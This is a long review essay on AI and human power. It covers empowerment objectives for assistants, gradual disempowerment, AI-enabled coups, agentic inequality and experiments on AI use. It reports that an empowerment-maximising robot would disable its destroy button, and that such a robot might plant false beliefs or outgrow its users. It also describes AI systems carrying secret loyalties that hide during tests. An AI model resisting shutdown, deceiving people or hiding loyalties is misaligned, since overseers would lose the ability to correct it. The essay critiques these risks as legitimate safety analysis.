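*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment is a poor choice for this purpose. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. An assistant can switch on either the controls that lead to these goals or a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment.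 With the useful controls, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which allows only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the board, and the person would have plenty of influence but couldn't get anything they wanted.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore build their measure out of goals. For each person *h* and possible goal *g*, they estimate *C*(*h*, *g*), the probability that *h* would reach *g* by trying to, with a reduction for delay. The estimate allows for human mistakes and for what people expect of one another. They combine the goals like this:

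power of *h* = log₂ of the sum of *C*(*h*, *g*)^*ζ* over all goals *g*

Somebody who can choose among *k* goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ *k* bits, so the three certain goals at the hub give log₂ 3 bits. The exponent *ζ*, which must exceed 1 and has a suggested value of 2, gives more weight to reliable options. At that value, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance give 0 bits, although the chances add up to 2 in both cases.

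A second formula combines people:

total power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−*ξ* × power of *h*) over all people *h*

The setting *ξ*, which is greater than 0, determines how strongly the formula favours equality. When *ξ* is 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to about 0.68, even though their separate scores still add up to 4. The formula especially protects people with few options. When *ξ* is 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. Most theories of fairness are less strict, but Heitzig and Potham chose this approach because their main worry is that AI will disempower people.

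The robot then estimates total power at each future time, gives less weight to the distant future, and allows for uncertainty. It usually takes higher-scoring actions, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

Using these formulas does not require knowing anyone's actual goals, but it does require a list of possible ones. A list full of trivial goals would bring back the problem of the seven switches. Whoever writes the list therefore partly determines what counts as power.

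### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out how the robot would behave in simple imaginary situations, and leave tests to later work. Much of this behaviour is what people would expect from a good assistant. The robot would offer a limited number of options, because people who make mistakes choose badly from a very long list. For one level of human accuracy, their formula gives about six options. The robot would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If they make mistakes 10 per cent of the time and delay does them little harm, it would ask once and then obey. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

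A less welcome prediction concerns a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. In most cases it would leave the pause button working, because people can always switch the robot back on. But it would disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. So a robot whose only purpose is to preserve human power may stop people from getting rid of it. Destroying the robot counts as one of the person's possible goals, but the formula can give more weight to everything else they would lose.

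Heitzig and Potham also expect, without formal analysis, that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when this helped them cooperate, and that it might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. They aren't sure these effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased total human power. That is too generous in the case of the destroy button. People need the button in case the robot has overestimated how useful it is, so whether the button works shouldn't depend on the robot's estimate.

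### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) tests a much simpler objective on real language models. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, because the model has guessed what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

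Empower takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation is. Because the probability falls as the continuation gets longer, Empower picks the longest one that stays above a set probability and trains the assistant to produce exactly that text. The reasoning is that programmers have little influence on how a program turns out when they type predictable code, so an assistant can type it for them without taking much influence away. The probability estimate gives only a rough upper bound on the empowerment of a single action.

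The team first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. The team then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

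| | Empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **People who would rather use it** | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| **Suggestions per person** | about 208 | about 333 |
| **Average length (characters)** | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| **Share of suggestions accepted** | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| **Characters deleted per accepted suggestion** | 9.56 | 12.91 |

A preference this strong would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The participants also tended to find Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most participants preferred Empower even though, judging by the averages, they each accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant.

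This is encouraging evidence about what people like, but Ellis and colleagues don't report whether the participants solved more problems with Empower, and a small study of competition puzzles may not carry over to ordinary software work. They also warn that somebody could train an assistant to empower itself, which would create a general power-seeking agent. This would take only a small change to the formula, replacing the person's actions with the assistant's.

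### Whose power rises and whose falls

An assistant that empowers its user can take power from somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't meet. They simulated grids where a user and a bystander walk towards changing targets while an assistant moves boxes that may block their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

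The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective greatly changed the rate even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The simulated bystanders never learned to work around the assistant, as real colleagues might, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices. But the results do show that the assistant can disempower people without a hostile goal if its goal leaves them out.

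An AI system and a person can also gain power together. Suppose the door to the hub is locked, so that the robot and its user can each reach only the left room. If the robot finds the key, both can reach four rooms, and each gains 2 bits. But if each room holds only one occupant, the robot can take the room its user wanted. In these models, then, an AI system can gain power without taking it from people, but helping its user is not enough to make it harmless. The outcome depends on the system's objective and on what people and machines have to share.

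Even when both gain, it matters who keeps the key. The user's 2 bits last only as long as the robot keeps opening the door, but Heitzig and Potham's measure counts them in full if the robot is expected to do so. Illich worried about this kind of dependence, and a score for *power to* can miss it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it would later start acting at random, or even try to reduce human power. A robot that planned this way would have a reason to give its user a copy of the key.

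## Arguments about institutions that need fewer people

People could lose power to AI even if no AI system seeks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for this, and contrasts it with the sudden takeovers that earlier writers on AI risk had described. It argues that companies and governments replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Each replacement may look sensible, but people could end up with little influence over the institutions they live under. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar outcome as humanity "going out with a whimper", a phrase repeated in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*.

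### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People control these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing.
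3. If AI replaces human work, this dependence weakens, and explicit control weakens with it.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

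The argument relies mainly on the claim that institutions depend on people. The members of an organisation can refuse its orders, so a government that taxed a poor region until families went hungry would risk refusals from clerks, police and soldiers with relatives there. Nobody designed this safeguard, which exists only because the work needs people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

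Votes and purchases would also count for less. A shopper influences what companies make only while she has money to spend, and most people get that money from wages. An election result matters only if officials carry it out, and a government that ignored the result today would risk strikes and disobedience from soldiers.

### Economy, culture and state

If AI takes over most paid work, companies will sell more to owners of capital, governments and other companies, and less to ordinary households. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. For example, a family might have a bigger house and free medical care but no say when a data centre takes the valley's water. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer count on meeting their basic needs.

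Until now, people have made nearly all the songs, jokes, religions and political ideas that other people take up. An idea that stopped its followers from working or feeding their children tended to die out with them. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, and also keeps them company, harmful ideas could spread simply because they hold attention.

A state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives its leaders reasons to educate them and to listen when they complain. Those reasons weaken if AI companies pay most of the tax and AI systems do most of the policing and paperwork.

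Trouble in one area can spread to the others. An AI company with large profits can pay for lobbying and advertising. Voters who spend their evenings with AI companions may come to favour looser rules for AI, which may then lead to more people losing their jobs. The same links can also help people, since a state can tax companies and customers can boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will count on one system to correct another while all of them are weakening.

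Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford research group Forethought, criticised the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. One of the paper's co-authors objected that he had ignored how the three areas affect one another. The co-author worried most that the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible would become popular. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could spread such ideas, but he asked why the three areas, which are in fairly good condition now, wouldn't reinforce one another and stay that way. It's a good question, because feedback amplifies a change but doesn't determine its direction. In the paper, most of the pressure towards disempowerment comes from the loss of paid work, so the argument depends heavily on how much power people get from being needed.

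### What a general strike costs

In a rough hypothetical example, a country's government collects 100 units of revenue a year. Before automation, 70 of them come from wages, through income tax and taxes on what workers buy. After automation, only 10 come from wages, and AI companies supply most of the rest. In both cases, every worker goes on strike and demands a one-off payment that would cost the government 3 units.

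| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue from wages (units a year)** | 70 | 10 |
| **Revenue lost in a one-month strike** | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| **Length of strike that costs 3 units** | about 16 days | about 110 days |

Before automation, the government saves money by paying if it expects the strike to last much more than two weeks. After automation, it can hold out for more than three months, by which time many strikers will have spent their savings.

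The table counts only revenue from wages. This understates the strikers' power before automation, because companies without workers also make no profits for the government to tax. After automation, a small number of people may still repair the power stations and data centres that generate the other 90 units, and a strike by a few hundred of them could cost the government more revenue than a strike by everybody else.

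Something similar may have happened when countries switched from coal to oil. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that miners and railwaymen could cut off an industrial country's energy, and used this power to win the vote and welfare. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could move it by pipeline and tanker, so strikes could less easily stop the supply. Workers in rich countries nevertheless kept the vote and most of their welfare, which suggests that rights can outlast the bargaining power that won them, at least for some decades.

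### The intelligence curse

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little from its taxpayers. Many such countries do worse for their people than their wealth would suggest, a problem known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could create the same problem almost everywhere. Rulers and companies that earn their money from AI would have less reason to spend it on schools, hospitals or roads, because they would get little return from doing so.

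In a comment on the announcement of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quotes research on Chile, which conquered rich nitrate fields in the nineteenth century. By 1900 nitrate and iodine made up 14 per cent of the economy but supplied half of the government's revenue, so the state could grow without confronting the country's extreme inequality. Chile's history also shows that being needed is not enough to protect people. Nitrate had to be dug by hand, but when the miners went on strike in 1907, the army shot them at a school in Iquique. Estimates of the death toll range from just over a hundred to more than two thousand.

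The wider evidence for a resource curse is mixed. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past over a much longer period and found no general tendency for resources to make countries more authoritarian. Some countries may rely on oil because bad government has already held back their other industries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one.

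An oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and police, but AI might replace them too, which would make the resource curse worse. However, oil keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, while an AI company has to keep improving its models or lose customers to a cheaper rival. Competition may therefore pass much of the benefit to users and leave less revenue for a government. Unlike oil, AI can also inform people directly. For example, a chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement to anyone who has access to it.

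*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one of the essays, also argues that AI could make it harder for ambitious people to displace those already in power. Rich and powerful people have always had to recruit talented outsiders, who sometimes rose to replace them. They would need fewer such recruits if money could buy talent directly, in the form of data centres and AI workers. This seems the more robust part of the case, since it would hold even in a country that paid everyone a generous income.

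Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, and to spread it widely. Institutions would then still need people, but the competitive pressure that Gwern described works against this, because companies usually cut salary costs when they can.

### Workers who never refuse

Davidson takes deliberate seizures of power more seriously than gradual disempowerment. He described the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs many others to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

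AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which it could happen:

- A head of state openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and then orders them to keep him in office.
- Somebody at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty. The systems behave normally in tests and in the armies and ministries that buy them, until he tells them to act. If they help to build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on.
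- A few people have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could run huge numbers of copies and have, in effect, a private workforce of experts.

These AI agents need no ambition of their own to help an ambitious person carry out a coup. The more reliably an agent obeys, the more useful it is for this purpose. Safety researchers who succeed in making AI do exactly what its controller wants could therefore make a coup easier, unless developers also limit what a controller may order.

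The report therefore recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable ones. An army could buy from several suppliers so that one company's hidden loyalty wouldn't give that company control of all the army's AI systems. The people who could adopt these rules include some who might break them. But a chief executive also has to worry that an engineer will plant a secret loyalty, and a president has to worry about her generals, so each has a selfish reason to want inspections, at least of the others.

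### Unequal agents

Power can shift less dramatically if some people have more and better AI agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides these differences into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability covers whether an agent is offered and whether a person can afford it, use it and speak its language. Quality covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which other software and databases it can use. Suppose a tenant with one free agent disputes her rent with a company that owns ten thousand flats. The company's agent may run on a better model and have a private database of past disputes that shows when tenants usually give up.

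Quantity is the most unusual part of the framework. A richer person could always buy a better typewriter, but had no use for a hundred of them. Someone who can pay for a hundred agents can have them pursue a hundred lines of inquiry at once, which is more like employing staff. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that adding agents can improve performance, especially on hard tasks, but that the gains shrink sharply when the agents are very alike, because they keep producing the same answers. The landlord would therefore gain little from putting a thousand copies of one agent onto the tenant's case. Having more agents matters more when volume itself counts, for instance if a company floods a public consultation with comments or disputes ten thousand rents at the same time.

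Agents may also compete with one another, so that a negotiation between two people becomes one between their agents. The result can be bad for customers even when nobody intends harm. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Sharp and colleagues don't think greater inequality is inevitable. If agents keep getting cheaper, a small firm could run operations that used to need a large staff, and a cheap agent might be good enough for most purposes. Whoever controls access to the software that agents need could still undo these gains. If a bank or an online shop admitted its own agent and blocked its customers' agents, giving everyone a free agent would do little good. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend most on their agents, so they would suffer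 most if the company providing them raised its prices or its service failed.

### Whether people would still own the machines

Davidson's main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would own the AI. If human work becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might drive their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, since people can make more computers quickly. Governments could also tax those wages heavily. Davidson concludes that a small fraction of people might gain enormous economic power, but he sees no reason why humanity as a whole should lose economic power.

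Owners don't need to understand a business to profit from it. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* remarked that he has very little idea what his shares are doing, yet companies serve their shareholders fairly well. Experience supports this argument, because shareholders have long dealt with managers who know more than they do and have mostly done well.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that it is hard to own a share of a rapidly changing economy, citing Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. A fund that owns every listed company still misses those that have not yet gone public. Another defender of the paper pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, with or without an AI adviser. But the rules that prevent such investments would restrict AI systems at least as much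 as people, so they explain why some people would get richer than others, but not why AI would get richer than people.

Kulveit's second reply is more persuasive. Property exists only as long as a state enforces it, and people who live on investments or benefits rely on the state more than people who can work. The same defender said that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody can earn a living, everyone is in the pensioner's position.

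Pensioners, however, do rather well in most democracies, although the economy could manage without their work. They vote, and workers who expect to grow old support them. Their case shows that political power can protect people whose work nobody needs, but we can't tell from it what would happen if there were no workers left to support them.

### Whether votes and offices would keep their force

Davidson also doubts that the people who run states and AI companies would lose power by accident. There are only a few dozen of them, he says, and if AI advisers told them the truth, they would see the danger and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that AI which does what people want is about ten times more likely to leave a few people with far too much power than to leave all humans without power.

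Kulveit thinks this gives too much credit to those nominally in charge, who are often more like servants of the organisation than its masters. British officials have collected customs in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. The king once decided what people paid and could spend the money, but he now does neither. Another participant objected that kings lost their power through violence, since Charles I was executed after losing a war with Parliament and James II was overthrown. Violence did break the king's power in the seventeenth century, but the rest faded through habit. No monarch has vetoed an act of Parliament since 1708, and nobody had to fight a war to prevent each veto.

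Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state in general, people in office might only sign what the systems had prepared. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, and he expects that officials and citizens would resist. This is a real difficulty, but Kulveit leaves out the possibility that AI systems could take orders from elected ministers within limits set by laws and courts, as human civil servants already do. Davidson adds that an AI system that really served the state ought to pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

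Ordinary voters have less to rely on than presidents. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once citizens have nothing to offer economically, he expects that they will only be able to demand a share of what AI produces through activism. A government that gives them a share may then fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI, though how far behind would depend on the size of the share. If AI makes a country ten times richer, it could pay everyone today's average income and still have nine tenths of its income left to compete with.

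### Advisers for people who have none

Rich people already have lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to act for them. A cleaner who wants to challenge a benefit decision may have only a leaflet, so she stands to gain more from a competent AI agent than a millionaire does. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could fill in her forms, find payments she is entitled to, and warn her about deceptive prices. They also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires the state to guarantee everyone access to a useful agent.

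Davidson thinks many of the problems of overseeing an automated government could be solved if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their possible remedies. An agent could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its user how the bill would affect her rent, which few voters have time to work out themselves.

The cleaner's agent would help her only if it worked for her. A company that provides it for free may want it to recommend certain products, and a government that provides it may not want it to find every payment. Access to honest advice doesn't always help either. As one of the paper's defenders noted, political leaders can already get good advice, but they regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. People may likewise prefer an agent that flatters them.

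Influence over what people want is harder still to guard against. Davidson thinks that if people keep their money, they will keep control of culture, because companies will make what they want to buy. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want. He gives the example of poorly paid people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate, including the opinions of people millions of times richer. But another reader thought groups defending human interests might need only a small share of the money, perhaps 1 per cent, to make equally engaging material. If that is right, whether a platform lets people see both kinds of material matters more than who can pay for the most.

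### Whether people would resist

Davidson thinks people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens because they would see it coming, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could react. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) and argues that resistance would change the course of events. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed how others used it.

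He also argues that people act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise years before it can. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks that the most serious disruptions may come from such breaks as well as from advanced AI itself. He doesn't estimate how likely such a break is, and he accepts that his historical comparisons can only suggest what to look for. He also lists social forces that could help AI advance, such as people's attachment to AI systems and the difficulty of reversing a technology once society is organised around it.

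Expectations affect when people act. In the invented country, a strike threatens seven times as much revenue when wages supply 70 units as when they supply 10. Workers who wait until they have lost their jobs will have a stronger grievance but much less power to act on it. The best time to demand shares in AI companies, or a legal right to part of their profits, is therefore while employers still need workers. But most workers will still have jobs then, and many will be getting useful help from AI, so they may be hard to persuade to strike.

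## Experiments with people who use AI

Researchers can test how much AI helps the people who use it by giving an assistant to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing the results. If they assign the assistant at random, the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

These experiments can measure several outcomes, and AI may improve some while worsening others. A person may work faster with an assistant but do worse once it is gone, or get more answers right but make fewer of the decisions herself. The gains may also go mainly to beginners or mainly to experts, which changes the balance of power between them.

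### Early studies of office work

In the best-known early trial, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided, and about half could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time on average, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained most.

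Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern among 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, and some workers got it months before others, so the economists compared those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the workers who got it first weren't chosen at random. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

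Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the assistant helped beginners by passing on what the best workers did, since it had learned from the company's own conversations. But the company can now pass those workers' skills on to anyone it hires. McCormick's moulding machines had a similar effect on skilled iron moulders, who also lost their union, unlike the workers in the support study. A worker who resolves 15 per cent more complaints has gained *power to* do her job. Whether she can also ask for higher pay depends on how easily the company could replace her, which the study didn't measure.

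Weaker workers don't always gain most from AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites earlier studies of consulting, legal questions and writing in which they did, but also a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which they didn't. Business advice from GPT-4 improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for those doing badly. One possible reason for the difference is that a support worker can send a suggested reply as it stands, while a shopkeeper has to judge which advice suits her shop.

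### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for METR with 16 programmers who knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. These programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI for.

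The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the slowdown may have been very small. The programmers' misjudgement is more striking than the slowdown, because they had just done the work themselves. It is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

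METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

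METR believes these figures understate the benefit, because the programmers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but says this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

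One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The comparison recalls Illich's complaint that fast transport tends to become compulsory. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI may show how useful the tools had become or how much people had come to depend on them, and the trial can't separate the two.

### Beginners in a laboratory

AI would empower people most if it let beginners do experts' work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, a skill that worries governments because somebody could misuse it.

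All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The trial is poor evidence that chatbots made no difference, because its results are consistent with chatbots cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

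Other results from the trial suggest that chatbots helped modestly. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with chatbots succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people with chatbots reached the step than people without. In an analysis added afterwards, the team estimated that chatbots raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

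Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

Beginners do much better when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9. Laboratory work also requires steady hands and a sense of when something looks wrong, which a beginner with a chatbot still has to acquire. Neither result rules out that newer models could help more, particularly with the DNA sequences that the chatbots in the laboratory trial often got wrong.

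### When the AI is taken away

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied how practising mathematics with AI affected what nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school could do without it. In lessons, some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their notes and textbooks. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI.

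Pupils who used the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the higher practice scores did not lead to a measurable gain in what the pupils could do by themselves.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also looked at whether people give up sooner. The researchers analysed results from 585 American adults in an experiment with fractions. After three easy questions, everyone worked through 11 problems, and a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given each solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.

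People who had lost the assistant solved 71 per cent of these problems, against 77 per cent for those who never had it, a gap that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. They skipped 10 per cent, against 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier experiment with 305 people had found much larger gaps (57 against 74 per cent solved, and 20 against 11 per cent skipped). But it had excluded weak participants based on their scores during practice, when the AI could hide their weakness. When Liu and colleagues fixed this, the gap in solved problems shrank by about two thirds. At least with fractions, there is weaker evidence that AI makes people give up than that it leaves them less practised.

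Part of the explanation may be that people without AI had just solved or attempted 11 problems by themselves, while most of those with AI said they had mainly asked for the answers. Those who asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to ask for hints, so the people who did may have been more motivated to begin with.

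Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among people learning a skill for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others, a gap that chance would produce about 1 per cent of the time. All of the assistant's users finished the tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI didn't. But they weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

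Again, the way people used the AI seems to matter. Four people who let it write everything finished quickest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. The groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, but the difference is plausible, because people learn a lot from getting stuck.

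People can lose a skill without losing power. Many can no longer do long division, but few miss it, because calculators are cheap and nobody can withdraw them all at once. A chatbot, however, is usually a rented service, so a person who can't work without it depends on the company that sets its price and rules. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was in finding and explaining errors, a skill people will need if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, their main job will be to supervise AI.

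However, these tests took place minutes or at most weeks after people used AI, so they don't show what happens to somebody who uses it every day for ten years.

### Accepting wrong answers

A user may keep her skills but stop using her judgment. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

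In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently argue for the tempting wrong answer to others.

| | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 45.8% | 42.5–49.2% |
| **Chatbot gives the right answer** | 71.0% | 67.9–74.1% |
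| **Chatbot gives the wrong answer** | 31.5% | 28.3–34.6% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half of the time.

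The 80 per cent figure overstates how gullible people were, because the planted answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, its bad advice lowered their share of correct answers by roughly 27 percentage points.

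Trusting the chatbot wasn't foolish either. If it was right on half of the puzzles, people with access to it got about 51 per cent correct overall, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. But they gave up some independence, and their results now depended heavily on the hidden instructions, which moved the share of correct answers by almost 40 points. This gives whoever writes the instructions considerable *power over* users, and in ordinary use the writer is often the company that runs the chatbot.

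People can resist wrong advice when they have a reason to. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But immediate feedback is rare outside experiments. A manager who accepts bad advice about whom to hire may not find out for a year, or ever.

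Shaw and Nave conclude that AI is more than a tool, because it takes part in people's thinking as a "functional cognitive agent". Their experiments don't require this conclusion, since the chatbot could only answer questions people asked it. A printed answer sheet with half the answers wrong might have misled people in much the same way.

### Assistants that leave decisions to the user

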